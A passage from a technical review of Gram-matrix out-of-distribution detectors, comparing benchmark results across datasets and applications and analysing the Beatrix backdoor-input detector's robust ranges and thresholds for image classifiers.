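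The benchmark also included tests that held out some classes of a dataset and trained on the others, so the held-out images had the same style as the training images. Over four such tests, the Gram detector averaged 0.661, the Mahalanobis detector 0.626, and confidence 0.839.

Each method ran only once in that version. For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues trained three networks for each of the smaller datasets. They tuned settings on OOD images from classes that do not appear in the test, which removes the advantage that the Mahalanobis detector had in 2020. They also listed the Mahalanobis detector twice, once with only the last features and once with several layers. The table shows AUROC on near-OOD and far-OOD images:

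| Training set | Confidence | Mahalanobis, last features | Mahalanobis, several layers | Gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.842 / 0.897 | 0.604 / 0.739 | 0.587 / 0.717 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.587 / 0.694 | 0.463 / 0.660 | 0.517 / 0.734 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.833 / 0.901 | 0.619 / 0.747 | 0.543 / 0.693 | 0.677 / 0.712 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.760 / 0.852 | 0.554 / 0.743 | 0.497 / 0.675 | 0.617 / 0.797 |

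Confidence beat the Gram detector in all eight comparisons. It also takes much less computation, since the network computes it anyway. In the first version's timings on CIFAR-100, the Gram detector took 234 seconds, compared with 77 for confidence.

The Gram detector did better than the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector in six of the eight comparisons, and better than the last-feature version in four, including both comparisons on the full ImageNet. But the relative Mahalanobis distance of Ren and colleagues, which also needs only the last features, beat the Gram detector in every comparison, scoring 0.770 and 0.864 on the full ImageNet.

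Both multi-layer methods did badly on CIFAR-10, while the Mahalanobis detector did well with only the last features. So the early layers, which helped so much in the 2020 tests, may hurt detection when the OOD images have no resizing noise. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector also depends on how its layers are combined, and a poor combination could hurt it too. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) still reports that detector's scores with a caution.

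The Gram detector also varied more between training runs than most methods. On CIFAR-10, its standard deviation over three networks was 4.8 points for near-OOD images and 3.2 for far-OOD images, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for the confidence detector. Sastry and Oore's figures for each architecture come from a single network, so some may be unusually high or low by chance.

### Why the results disagree

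Different test sets cannot fully explain the difference, because both evaluations include CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Sastry and Oore report an AUROC of 0.790 for this pair on their ResNet and 0.720 on their DenseNet. In version 1.5, the near-OOD score for CIFAR-10 is 0.587, averaged over CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. If the CIFAR-100 score were still 0.720, the Tiny ImageNet score would have to be about 0.45, which is worse than guessing. More likely, the detector also did worse on CIFAR-100.

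A similar calculation works for the far-OOD score of 0.717, which averages house numbers, textures, handwritten digits and scenes. In 2020 the mean AUROC on house numbers was 0.993 for the two networks trained on CIFAR-10. Their mean detection rate on textures was 85.3%, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.853 = 0.81. If both results carried over, digits and scenes would average at most 0.53, which is close to chance. That would be surprising, because the detector is supposed to do best on images that look nothing like the training set.

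The remaining possible explanations for the differences are the networks and the code. Sastry and Oore tested a 34-layer ResNet that Lee and colleagues had trained, while Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet for 100 epochs with their own recipe. Results vary widely between training runs, which suggests that the choice of network matters, but differences of 13 to 20 points are large even compared with a standard deviation of 4.8.

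Implementations of the Gram detector also differ in ways that could change the result, such as which layers and orders they use and how they add up the deviations. Leaving out the division by layer means would not by itself explain a low near-OOD score, because it raised Sastry and Oore's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 on the ResNet from 0.790 to 0.842. Running the original code and the benchmark's code on the same network would separate the effect of the code from that of the training.

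The Mahalanobis rows show how much a benchmark score can depend on such details. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the Mahalanobis detector's near-OOD score rose from 0.665 in the first version to 0.842 in version 1.5, although both versions used an 18-layer ResNet and the same two sources of near-OOD images. The Gram detector scored 0.586 and 0.587. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent implementations, because the two versions belong to the same project and may share code.

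On the full ImageNet, the change of test sets probably matters more. The first version included digits, house numbers and textures in its far-OOD sets. Version 1.5 kept the textures but replaced the digits and house numbers with photographs of plants and animals and a varied collection of other images. The Gram detector's far-OOD score fell from 0.892 to 0.797, while the confidence detector's score barely changed (0.862 and 0.852). This again suggests that the Gram detector depends on large differences in low-level appearance.

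Other comparisons use different layers for the two detectors. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) computes Gram deviations at every layer but computes the Mahalanobis baseline only at the layer before the class scores. Any advantage for the Gram detector in this setup might come entirely from the extra layers.

Sensitivity to appearance also causes errors on normal images. Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and newly collected pictures of the ImageNet classes to the normal test set, and the near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than 10 points. A detector built on texture statistics would seem especially prone to such false alarms.

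### Vision transformers

The Gram results above come from convolutional networks, and they may not carry over to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process a vector of activations for each patch. Zhang and colleagues compared several strong detectors on a ResNet and two transformers trained on ImageNet. The two best methods on the ResNet performed much worse on the transformers, while the relative Mahalanobis distance performed much better. Zhang and colleagues suspect that most detectors suit convolutional networks because researchers designed them with those networks in mind.

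The Gram formula applies unchanged to a transformer, with patches in place of positions. A common model cuts a 224 × 224 image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches and has 768 channels, so each layer gives a 768 × 196 matrix of activations. Unlike in a convolutional network, the activations passed between layers can be negative, so products can cancel at odd orders. The number of positions also stays at 196 in every layer, while a ResNet's early maps are much larger than its late ones. The gap between low and high orders depends partly on the number of positions, so results on which layers and orders work best in a ResNet are a poor guide to a transformer.

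### Adding confidence or outlier exposure

Confidence is better than the Gram detector on near-OOD images and was much worse on far-OOD images in the 2020 tests, so it makes sense to combine them. Sastry and Oore tried two ways, both on a Wide ResNet. One is the division by confidence from their published method. The other rescales the Gram score and subtracts the confidence:

combined score = (Gram score) / (largest Gram score on held-out normal images) − confidence

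The two formulas can rank images differently. Suppose the largest Gram score on normal images is 50, one normal image has a Gram score of 35 and a confidence of 0.95, and a near-OOD image has a Gram score of 12 and a confidence of 0.4. Division gives the normal image a higher score (35/0.95 = 36.8) than the OOD image (12/0.4 = 30), although the OOD image should score higher. Subtraction, which first divides the Gram scores by 50, ranks them correctly, with 0.70 − 0.95 = −0.25 for the normal image and 0.24 − 0.40 = −0.16 for the OOD image. This rescaling keeps the Gram scores of normal images at about 1 or less, so confidence can determine the ranking of images with unremarkable Gram scores. A far-OOD image with a Gram score of 500 still scores at least 10 − 1 = 9, whatever its confidence.

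The subtraction formula's weakness is that its scale depends on one held-out image. If that image has an extreme Gram score, the first term becomes tiny for nearly all other images and the combined score reduces to confidence.

The subtraction results come from networks trained with outlier exposure, a method by Hendrycks and colleagues that adds unrelated images to the training data and teaches the network to give them equal probabilities for all classes. The table shows detection rates at 5% false alarms on these networks:

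| Training set | OOD set | Confidence | Gram | Gram divided by confidence | Rescaled Gram minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 73.9 | 38.9 | 58.5 | 72.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 17.4 | 7.5 | 13.8 | 16.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 98.0 | 97.6 | 99.1 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 56.2 | 84.8 | 87.9 | 85.6 |

Subtraction came within about a point of the confidence score on the near-OOD pairs, and both combinations beat confidence and the Gram score on house numbers. Subtraction helped most on cropped LSUN images with the network trained on CIFAR-100, where confidence detected 69.5%, the Gram score 69.7%, and subtraction 83.1%. The two scores must therefore have been detecting partly different images. On shrunken Tiny ImageNet images, however, subtraction lowered the same network's detection rate from 96.3% with the Gram score alone to 92.8%.

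Without outlier exposure, division helped little with near-OOD images. With a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the detection rate for CIFAR-100 images from 25.7% to 28.3%, compared with 37.0% using confidence alone.

Outlier exposure improves detection by confidence much more than detection by the Gram score. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it raised the detection rate from 37.0% to 73.9% for confidence, but by only about 12 points for the Gram detector. On house numbers and shrunken photographs, the Gram detector's results changed by about a point or less. This is expected because outlier exposure trains the network's final probabilities directly and changes the intermediate activations only as much as that training requires.

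The Gram detector does better than outlier exposure on some benchmarks and worse on others. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the Gram detector on ordinary networks detected 68.5% of texture images, while confidence after outlier exposure detected 45.6%. With house numbers as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, outlier exposure detected 99.9% of OOD images and the Gram detector 83.0%. The outlier-exposure results are published figures from a different network, so small differences mean little.

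*Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) also combines a version of outlier exposure with Gram matrices, and notes the same weakness on near-OOD images. Its extra training images come from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of both CIFAR datasets. Any improvement on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 may therefore depend on having outliers from the same source as the test images. A user facing unknown inputs would not have such outliers.

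### Higher moments in other detectors

*MahaVar* (2026) provides a controlled test of adding a third moment to an OOD detector. For each image, it computes the Mahalanobis distance to every class mean, then combines the smallest distance with the variance of the distances across classes. An extended version adds their skewness, a measure of asymmetry based on third powers:

score = −(smallest distance) + α × (variance of distances) + β × (skewness of distances)

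The weights α and β are constants, and a higher score means a more normal image. Skewness distinguishes sets of distances that have the same mean and variance but different shapes. For example, distances of 1, 9, 9, 9 and 9, where one class is close and the rest are far away, have a skewness of −1.5, while 3.8, 3.8, 7.4, 11 and 11 have almost the same mean and variance but a skewness of zero.

On ImageNet, skewness slightly improved detection on most of the OOD datasets, averaged over a ResNet and two transformers. But the best β was positive for the ResNet and negative for both transformers, so the same asymmetry counted as a sign of a normal image on one network and of an OOD image on the others. *MahaVar* selects β on validation data, so a user without suitable validation images could get the sign wrong. Its main method omits skewness for these reasons.

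The test in *MahaVar* concerns moments of distances across classes, while a Gram matrix measures moments of activations across positions. The result therefore does not show whether high-order Gram matrices help, but it does show that a higher moment can contain some additional information and still be hardly worth using.

*Geometry over Density* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds against higher moments. If the measurements follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, and OOD inputs change only its variance, the average of their squares is the best possible statistic. Higher powers measure the same change less reliably because they are more sensitive to outliers.

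The size of the loss follows from the moments of a Gaussian. For large samples, estimating the variance to the same precision takes a third more measurements with fourth powers than with squares, 2.5 times as many with sixth powers, and 5.7 times as many with eighth powers. Diagonal Gram entries use squares at order 1, fourth powers at order 2 and eighth powers at order 4, so under these assumptions each higher order would make the detector worse.

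In Sastry and Oore's experiments, however, orders above 1 improved detection in 24 of 28 tests. The Gaussian assumption is probably wrong for these activations, which are often zero at most positions and large at a few. OOD images may also change the height of the peaks without changing the average square much. But 18 of the 28 tests used shrunken photographs, and resizing noise could well produce unusual peaks in the early layers. Repeating the single-order tests on properly resized images would show how much of the benefit of higher orders remains.

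## Results on medical images, sound and other scientific data

Most researchers who applied the OOD detector to their own data kept only order 1, usually to save computation. In the most informative comparison, on skin-lesion classifiers, a version without the higher orders did slightly better than the original, but it also differed in other ways.

### Skin lesions

Pacheco, Sastry and colleagues (2020), in *On Out-of-Distribution Detection Algorithms With Deep Neural Skin Cancer Classifiers*, adapted the Gram detector to close-up photographs of skin lesions. They tested it on four convolutional networks trained on ISIC 2019, a public collection with eight diagnostic classes. Their version, Gram-OOD*, makes three changes:

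- It computes order 1 only.
- It uses the outputs of activation functions and skips those of convolutions. Common activation functions set negative values to zero, so positive and negative products can no longer cancel.
- It rescales each layer's row sums to lie between 0 and 1 before recording their limits.

The rescaling formula is

rescaled row sum = (row sum − smallest) / (largest − smallest)

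If the description is read literally, the smallest and largest row sums are those of one layer on one image, so rescaling by them removes the overall strength of activation. For example, row sums of 2, 6 and 10 become 0, 0.5 and 1. Doubling every activation quadruples the sums to 8, 24 and 40, which also become 0, 0.5 and 1. The detector then measures only how activity is distributed among the channels.

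The table gives detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate, averaged over the four networks. The figures for confidence and the tuned Mahalanobis detector come from *A Multi-Scale Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermoscopic Images*, which used the same networks and OOD sets.

| OOD set | Confidence | Mahalanobis, tuned on OOD images | Mahalanobis, "unbiased" | Original Gram | Gram-OOD* |
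|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy skin, cropped from ISIC images | 19.4 | 73.1 | 36.7 | 74.8 | 74.9 |
| Healthy skin, from social networks | 14.0 | 81.2 | 70.2 | 81.5 | 83.5 |
| ImageNet photographs | 9.0 | 99.7 | 86.6 | 82.3 | 87.1 |
| Lesion images with a box added | 19.2 | 97.6 | 91.0 | 87.5 | 95.2 |
| Lesion images with a box over 70% of the lesion | 16.1 | 100.0 | 97.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Bowel tissue under a microscope | 11.5 | 99.5 | 89.6 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
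| Mean | 14.9 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 87.6 | 90.1 |

Gram-OOD* beat the original in 16 of the 24 combinations of network and OOD set, tied in 3 and lost in 5. About half of its average gain comes from the first set of images with boxes. Pacheco and colleagues conclude that skin-cancer detection does not require higher orders. Gram-OOD* does improve on the original without them, but it also adds rescaling, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropping them. Dropping them may have worsened detection, with the rescaling more than making up for the loss. Running Gram-OOD* again with orders 1 to 10 would test this.

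Confidence, which beat the Gram detector throughout OpenOOD version 1.5, did very badly here. One likely reason is these networks' balanced accuracy of only about 82%. A network that often assigns low confidence to normal images needs a low threshold to accept 95% of them, so many OOD images also pass.

"Unbiased" probably means that the Mahalanobis detector was not tuned on the OOD test sets, which would make the comparison fair. Gram-OOD* leads by 11 points on average in this comparison, and more than half of that lead comes from the cropped healthy skin. When the Mahalanobis detector is tuned on OOD images, it leads by 2 points.

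Pacheco and colleagues also tried to detect the images that ISIC 2019 labels as "unknown", which they consider a more realistic test. The mean AUROC was 0.54 for the Mahalanobis detector, 0.68 for the original Gram detector and 0.70 for Gram-OOD*. Even an AUROC of 0.70 is too low for a clinic to rely on.

### Capped activations and single layers

*A Multi-Scale Framework* also tested Gram-OOD* with activations capped at a fixed limit, between 0.6 and 1.0 depending on the network. The cap flattens the peaks that higher orders emphasise, yet the mean detection rate rose slightly, from 90.1% to 90.6%, with a small gain on every network. This suggests that the height of the peaks matters little on these images. The evidence is weak, because the paper describes the capped version as working on the penultimate layer, so it may also use fewer layers.

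At each earlier layer, the full multi-scale detector adds a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data. Each machine takes every channel's average absolute activation as input, with no products of channels. For each OOD set, the detector then uses whichever layer and method caught the most OOD images.

This raised the mean detection rate to 94.3%, but a user who doesn't know which OOD inputs to expect cannot choose a layer this way. The best layer also varied widely. On the DenseNet, it was layer 3 for cropped healthy skin and layer 74 for healthy skin from social networks. In most cases, a support vector machine beat the Gram matrix, so the gain over Gram-OOD* came largely from simple channel averages at a well-chosen layer.

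### Lung sounds, movement and a second skin dataset

Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, ran the original Gram detector, with all its orders, on three health classifiers. A DenseNet classifies skin lesions, and a ResNet classifies lung sounds from spectrograms (plots of frequency against time). The third, a network with five one-dimensional convolutions, recognises Parkinson's disease from accelerometer readings. Its feature maps are rows of time points, so the Gram formula sums over time.

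The comparison with the Mahalanobis detector is on equal terms, since neither detector used OOD data. Park and colleagues tuned the Mahalanobis detector's perturbation on altered normal inputs instead. They also tested the energy score, which combines all the class scores before softmax. The table shows detection rates at 5% false alarms:

| Normal data | OOD set | Mahalanobis | Gram | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
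| Skin lesions | Earlier lesion collection (ISIC 2017) | 10.1 | 25.9 | 14.3 |
| Skin lesions | Faces | 100.0 | 95.0 | 0.0 |
| Skin lesions | CIFAR-10 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 5.1 |
| Lung sounds | Sounds from online videos | 98.0 | 96.6 | 8.1 |
| Lung sounds | Lung sounds from another stethoscope | 45.6 | 41.8 | 7.3 |
| Movement | Everyday activities (MotionSense) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Movement | Everyday activities (MHEALTH) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
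| Movement | Simulated Parkinson's movements | 98.0 | 99.0 | 70.0 |

The Gram and Mahalanobis detectors both caught at least 95% of unrelated inputs. The Mahalanobis detector did better on four sets, the Gram detector did better on two, and they tied on two. Orders were not tested separately, so the results don't show whether order 1 alone would have done as well.

Some of these sets contain the network's own classes, so they are not strictly OOD, but flagging them can still be useful. On recordings from the other stethoscope, the lung-sound network's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 2.1%. The Gram detector accepted 58% of those recordings, so the network misclassified at least 56% of all recordings from that stethoscope without warning. The low detection rate on ISIC 2017 is harder to judge, since it is an earlier version of the training data and many of its images may be ordinary.

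Park and colleagues also converted the deviation score into a number from 0 to 100 that patients could read. Deviations below the 5% false-alarm threshold map to numbers between 90 and 100, and larger deviations map to numbers from 90 down to 0. In an online survey with invented diagnoses, 192 people relied on this number when deciding which results to trust.

### Gravitational waves

Marianer, Poznanski and Prochaska (2020), in *A semi-supervised Machine Learning search for never-seen Gravitational-Wave sources*, used a Gram detector to look for unknown signals in data from the two LIGO observatories. They retrained a 152-layer ResNet to recognise 20 classes of spectrogram, mostly glitches (short bursts of instrument noise). They then searched about a million two-second spectrograms from each observatory.

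To save time, they computed only order-1 Gram matrices and used 26 layers, the outputs of every second block. They kept all the distinct Gram entries instead of row sums. They compared this with a density method that reduces the last hidden layer's features to two dimensions and flags points in sparse regions.

| Flagged spectrograms | Density | Gram |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of glitch | 163 | 176 |
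| No visible pattern | 183 | 122 |
| Test signals inserted by LIGO staff | 0 | 25 |
| Other | 40 | 55 |
| Total | 386 | 378 |

Neither method found a plausible astronomical signal. The inserted test signals are the best evidence that the Gram detector worked, because they were unlike anything in the training data and the density method missed them all.

The usual false alarm rate of 5% would have produced about 100,000 spectrograms to inspect, so the search needed a far lower rate. Marianer and colleagues set the threshold at 5,100 so that they could look at every flagged spectrogram. This is almost 200 times the average score on validation data, which equals the number of layers, 26. A detection rate measured at 5% false alarms gives little information about performance at such a high threshold.

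They also added simulated signals to the data. The Gram detector flagged more than half of the examples for three types of long signal with rising frequency, but the density method flagged none of them reliably. Both methods missed the short bursts and nearly all the simulated supernovae. The network itself assigned some of the missed signals to its catch-all class, "None of the Above". These included 14 kinds of supernova at 0.2 kiloparsecs (about 650 light years), a distance too short to be of practical use.

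Marianer and colleagues explain that short bursts resemble glitches in the training data. Using only order 1 may also have contributed, since a short burst occupies few positions in a spectrogram and a higher order would give its peak more weight. They did not run the full detector or a Mahalanobis detector, so their results don't show whether the higher orders would have helped.

### Classifying sounds by deviation

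*Improving Deep Learning Sound Events Classifiers Using Gram Matrix Feature-Wise Correlations* (Joia Neto, Pacheco and Luvizon, 2021) uses the deviation score to classify recordings rather than to reject inputs. The method compares each recording with the ranges of every class and picks the class with the smallest total deviation. If a recording has a deviation of 40 for "indoor", 12 for "outdoor" and 25 for "transportation", the method predicts "outdoor".

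The method uses the rescaled order-1 row sums of Gram-OOD* at selected layers. It selects layers by the Wasserstein distance between the deviations of a class's own training recordings and those of other classes' recordings. This distance measures how far one distribution has to move to match another. The class's own training recordings all have zero deviation, so the distance equals the average deviation of the other classes' recordings. The selection therefore tends to favour layers with many channels.

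Accuracy rose for all four networks on both datasets of everyday sound scenes. With three classes, the average rose from 92.0% to 93.3%. With ten classes, the paper reports an average gain of about 3 points, but its figures for the individual networks give an average gain of 1.6 points, from 61.5% to 63.1%. Gram ranges at order 1 therefore contain some information about the class that the network's final layer does not use. The experiment did not test OOD sounds or higher orders, and it had no Mahalanobis baseline.

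### Recent medical benchmarks

In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 detectors on microscope slides, surgical video and brain scans, and found that results from natural-image benchmarks did not carry over. The Gram detector's weak scores in OpenOOD are therefore a poor guide to its performance on medical images. They also measured separately whether detectors flag changed conditions, such as a different scanner or smoke in front of a surgical camera, which can make a diagnosis unreliable even if the classes stay the same.

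Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 detectors, including the Gram and Mahalanobis detectors, on images with small artefacts such as ink marks. Detection depended on whether the artefact's colour resembled that of the part of the image the network had learned to use. On a classifier of reddish skin lesions, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. Recolouring the artefacts in the same photographs helped rule out other differences between the images as the cause.

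On average, the effect was larger for detectors that use internal features, such as the Gram detector, than for confidence-based ones. Anthony and colleagues suggest that colour changes shift the features in directions that already vary a lot on normal images, and the Mahalanobis distance gives those directions little weight. Gram ranges could have a similar weakness, because an entry that varies a lot on normal images has a wide range. Tests on artefacts should therefore include several colours.

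### Simplifications and the normal data they need

On skin lesions, combining order 1, activation layers and rescaling preserved the original detector's performance, so Gram-OOD* is a reasonable starting point for similar images. The reduced versions for gravitational waves and sound produced useful results, but they were not compared with the full version, so the loss from simplifying is unknown.

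None of these detectors requires OOD examples, apart from the multi-scale one. They do need labelled normal data, and the amounts varied:

| Study | Orders | Layers | Normal data, including held-out parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacheco and colleagues | 1 | activation layers | 25,331 images, 8 classes |
| Park and colleagues, skin | all | all | 10,000 images, 7 classes |
| Park and colleagues, lungs | all | all | 6,898 recordings, 4 classes |
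| Park and colleagues, movement | all | all | readings from 3,100 people, 2 classes |
| Marianer and colleagues | 1 | 26 | 5,928 spectrograms, 20 classes |
| Joia Neto and colleagues | 1 | selected | 40 hours of audio per dataset, 3 or 10 classes |

The number of examples per class matters more than the total. Marianer and colleagues had 4,249 training spectrograms, or about 212 per class. By the 2/(n + 1) rule, about 0.9% of a normal spectrogram's Gram entries fall outside their ranges, compared with 0.04% for CIFAR-10. Their smallest class, a glitch called "Wandering line", had only three training examples, so the rule would put half of the entries outside their ranges. The Gram detector flagged 13 glitches of this type, and the density method flagged 3.

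Adding altered copies of the training data may not widen the detector's ranges enough for small classes. Marianer and colleagues enlarged their training set by shifting spectrograms in time, which helps to train the network. But a Gram matrix sums over positions, so a shifted copy has nearly the same entries as the original and barely widens the ranges. Small classes need new recordings, or copies altered in ways that change the activations themselves, such as by changing the loudness.

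## Scoring an input for backdoor detection

Ma and colleagues' Beatrix applies the same kind of range test as Sastry and Oore's OOD detector, but it takes the ranges from a small set of trusted images because the training set may contain triggers too faint to see. Most of the other differences between the two detectors follow from this.

### The procedure

1. Collect a few clean images of each class. The standard number is 30.
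2. Run them through the network and take the feature maps of one layer. Compute the Gram matrix at each order from 1 to P and keep every distinct entry.
3. For each class and entry, compute the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) over the clean images. The normal range runs from 10 MADs below the median to 10 MADs above it.
4. For a new input, compare each entry with the range for the predicted class. Much as in the OOD detector, the deviation of an entry outside the range is its distance from the nearer limit, divided by that limit.
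5. Average the deviations over all entries and orders. This is the deviation score.
6. To set the threshold, hold out a share 1/T of the clean images, compute the ranges from the rest, and score the held-out images. Repeat this T times and take a high percentile of the scores, such as the 95th.
7. Flag the input if its score exceeds the threshold.

| Step | Sastry and Oore | Beatrix |
|---|---|---|
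| Normal data | whole training set | about 30 trusted images per class |
| Layers | all | one |
| Orders | 1 to 10 | 1 to 9 at first, then 1 to 4 |
| Statistics | row sums | individual entries |
| Normal range | minimum to maximum | median ± 10 MAD |
| Combining deviations | sum within layers, divide by layer means, add | average |
| Threshold | percentile of normal test scores | percentile from repeated splits |

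Beatrix uses only one layer, so it does not need to put layers on a common scale. The average in step 5 divides every total by the same number, so it does not change how inputs rank. Ma and colleagues define the method for any layer but do not compare layers. Sastry and Oore found early layers most useful for OOD detection, but there is no such guidance for detecting triggers. A defender without triggered examples cannot find the best layer by experiment.

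### Why the range uses medians

Ma and colleagues treat each Gram entry separately because 30 images are too few to model how the entries vary together. A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries, or 525,312 over four orders, and 30 images cannot determine the covariance matrix that a multivariate Gaussian model would need. Ma and colleagues also argue that Gram entries already contain the relations between channels. This is only partly true, because two channels can break their usual relation while all their products stay within range, as the comparison with the Mahalanobis distance showed.

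Minimum and maximum values would also work badly with so few images. By the 2/(n + 1) rule, about 6.5% of a clean image's entries, or about 34,000 in this layer, would fall outside ranges set by 30 other images, so ordinary variation would make up much of the score. If an entry follows a normal distribution, 10 MADs equal 6.7 standard deviations, so a clean image's value almost never falls outside the 10-MAD range.

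The large multiplier also leaves room for errors in estimating the MAD. For normally distributed values, the standard error of the MAD is roughly 20% with 30 images and 40% with 8. Even if the estimate is 40% too low, the limits are still about four standard deviations from the median.

The other reason for using the median is that a few poisoned images may get into the clean set. Suppose an entry takes the values 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12 on five clean images. The median is 10, and the distances from it are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the MAD is 1. The range is 0 to 20, and a triggered input with a value of 26 has a deviation of (26 − 20) / 20 = 0.3.

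Now suppose the defender unknowingly adds a triggered image with a value of 26 to the clean set:

| Range | Upper limit before | Upper limit after | Deviation of 26 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum to maximum | 12 | 26 | 0 |
| Mean ± 10 standard deviations | 20.6 | 71.9 | 0 |
| Median ± 10 MAD | 20 | 20.5 | 0.27 |

The median moves only to 10.5 and the MAD stays at 1, so the detector still registers later inputs with the same value.

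In this example, the protection fails when three of the eight values are poisoned. With two poisoned values of 26, the range is 1 to 21 and the deviation is 0.24. With three, the median rises to 11.5 and the MAD to 2, so the upper limit becomes 31.5 and the deviation is 0. A median can withstand contamination of up to half the data, but the range fails sooner because the factor of 10 magnifies any growth in the MAD.

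### Errors below the range and at zero

The lower limit often has no effect. When the MAD is at least a tenth of the median, the limit is zero or less, so no entry can fall below it if activations are non-negative. In the example above, the limit is exactly 0, so even a channel whose activations are all zero has no deviation.

For a normally distributed entry, the lower limit is above zero only if the standard deviation is less than about 15% of the mean. Many entries probably vary more than this, because a Gram entry grows with the square of the activations, so making every activation 10% stronger raises all order-1 entries by 21%. Where the lower limit is zero or below, Beatrix can detect unusually strong activity but not unusually weak activity.

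This could lose useful evidence. A triggered picture of a truck that the network labels "bird" may lack the activity that birds normally produce and also have extra activity from the trigger. The loss is limited, though, because a non-negative value below a positive limit can have a deviation of at most 1.

One possible remedy is to compute the median and MAD of the entries' logarithms. In the example, this gives a range of about 3.9 to 25.9. The lower limit works again, but a value of 26 barely exceeds the upper limit, so the multiplier would need to be smaller. Entries of exactly zero would need separate treatment.

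When activations can be negative, the published formula has a more serious fault, because an abnormal entry can lower the deviation score. Ma and colleagues divide by the limits themselves, whereas Sastry and Oore divide by their absolute values. If the lower limit is −2 and an input has a value of −5, the published formula gives a deviation of (−2 + 5) / (−2) = −1.5, while dividing by the absolute value gives 1.5. The same error occurs above the range if the upper limit is negative.

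Ma and colleagues use a pre-activation ResNet for their small images. Each block of that network ends with an addition rather than an activation function, so its output can be negative. Code for Beatrix should therefore divide by the absolute value of the limit, as pytorch-ood does in its version of the OOD detector. One way to test this is to score a value below a negative limit and confirm that its deviation is positive.

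A MAD of zero causes a different problem. Suppose a channel is silent on most images of a class and its diagonal entry is 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5 on five clean images. The median and MAD are both 0, so the range contains only 0 and the formula divides by zero for any other value. Adding 0.000001 to the limit, as pytorch-ood does, avoids the division by zero, but a value of 5 then has a deviation of five million. Even after averaging over 525,312 entries, this one entry adds about 9.5 to the score, although one of the five clean images had the same value and a minimum-to-maximum range would include it.

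Products of two channels are even more likely to be zero on most images, because both channels must be active at the same position. Before using the ranges, a defender should count the entries whose MAD is zero. Setting a minimum width for every range, or leaving out the entries with zero MAD, would prevent a few such entries from dominating the score.

### Setting a threshold with few images

The repeated splits let each clean image be used both to set the ranges and to test them, though never in the same round. This is closer to cross-validation than to bootstrapping, the term Ma and colleagues use, because a bootstrap draws images with replacement. With 30 images and T = 5, each round computes the ranges from 24 images and scores the other 6. If every image is held out once, this gives 30 scores per class.

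Thirty scores are too few for a precise threshold. If a defender sets each class's threshold at the second-highest of its 30 scores, aiming for a false alarm rate of about 5%, the actual rate will be between about 1% and 15% in nine cases out of ten. Combining the scores of 43 traffic-sign classes gives 1,290 scores and a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points in the false alarm rate, but a single threshold may produce many more false alarms in some classes than in others. The paper does not specify which kind of threshold it uses.

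The threshold is also more sensitive to contamination than the ranges are. If 5 of a class's 30 supposedly clean images contain triggers, they account for 17% of its scores. The 95th percentile then falls among the scores of the triggered images, so most later inputs with similar triggers would pass. A threshold combined across all 43 classes barely changes if only one class is contaminated, because the 5 triggered images account for 0.4% of the scores.

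### Tests of the clean set and the range

Ma and colleagues tested Beatrix mainly against a sample-specific backdoor, on CIFAR-10, traffic signs, faces and 100 ImageNet classes. The standard 30 images per class are 0.6% of the training set for CIFAR-10 and 6% for their ImageNet subset. They then varied the clean set in three ways:

- **Size.** Beatrix still identified the infected class with only 8 clean images.
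- **Contamination.** It still worked when up to 5 of the 30 images in a class (about 16%) carried triggers.
- **Altered images.** It still worked when the clean images had random changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, even if all 30 had them.

These tests measured whether the second stage found the infected class, and success at that does not guarantee accurate decisions about single inputs. With 8 clean images, even setting the threshold at their highest score gives an expected false alarm rate of 1/9, or 11%. If each class has its own threshold, bringing the expected rate down to 5% takes at least 19 clean scores per class. The second stage tolerates these false alarms better because it compares whole groups of inputs.

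Ma and colleagues also compared Beatrix with Sastry and Oore's detector on contaminated clean data and found Beatrix much more robust. They attribute this to the fragile way Sastry and Oore's detector measures deviation. The example above supports that explanation, since a single poisoned value made the minimum-to-maximum range useless. But the detectors also differ in the orders and layers they use, so a cleaner test would replace only the range and keep everything else the same.

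A separate ablation replaced the median and MAD with the mean and variance. Since half of the test images were clean, the published precision and recall determine the false alarm rates in this table:

| Dataset | Range based on | Triggered images caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Median and MAD | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Traffic signs | Mean and variance | 99.5% | 6.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Median and MAD | 99.0% | 4.8% |
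| CIFAR-10 | Mean and variance | 95.0% | 25% |

The MAD version caught more triggered images and raised fewer false alarms on both datasets, with most of the improvement in false alarms. The paper does not give the width of the range in the mean-and-variance version, so a difference in width could explain part of the gap.

### How many orders, and how long they take

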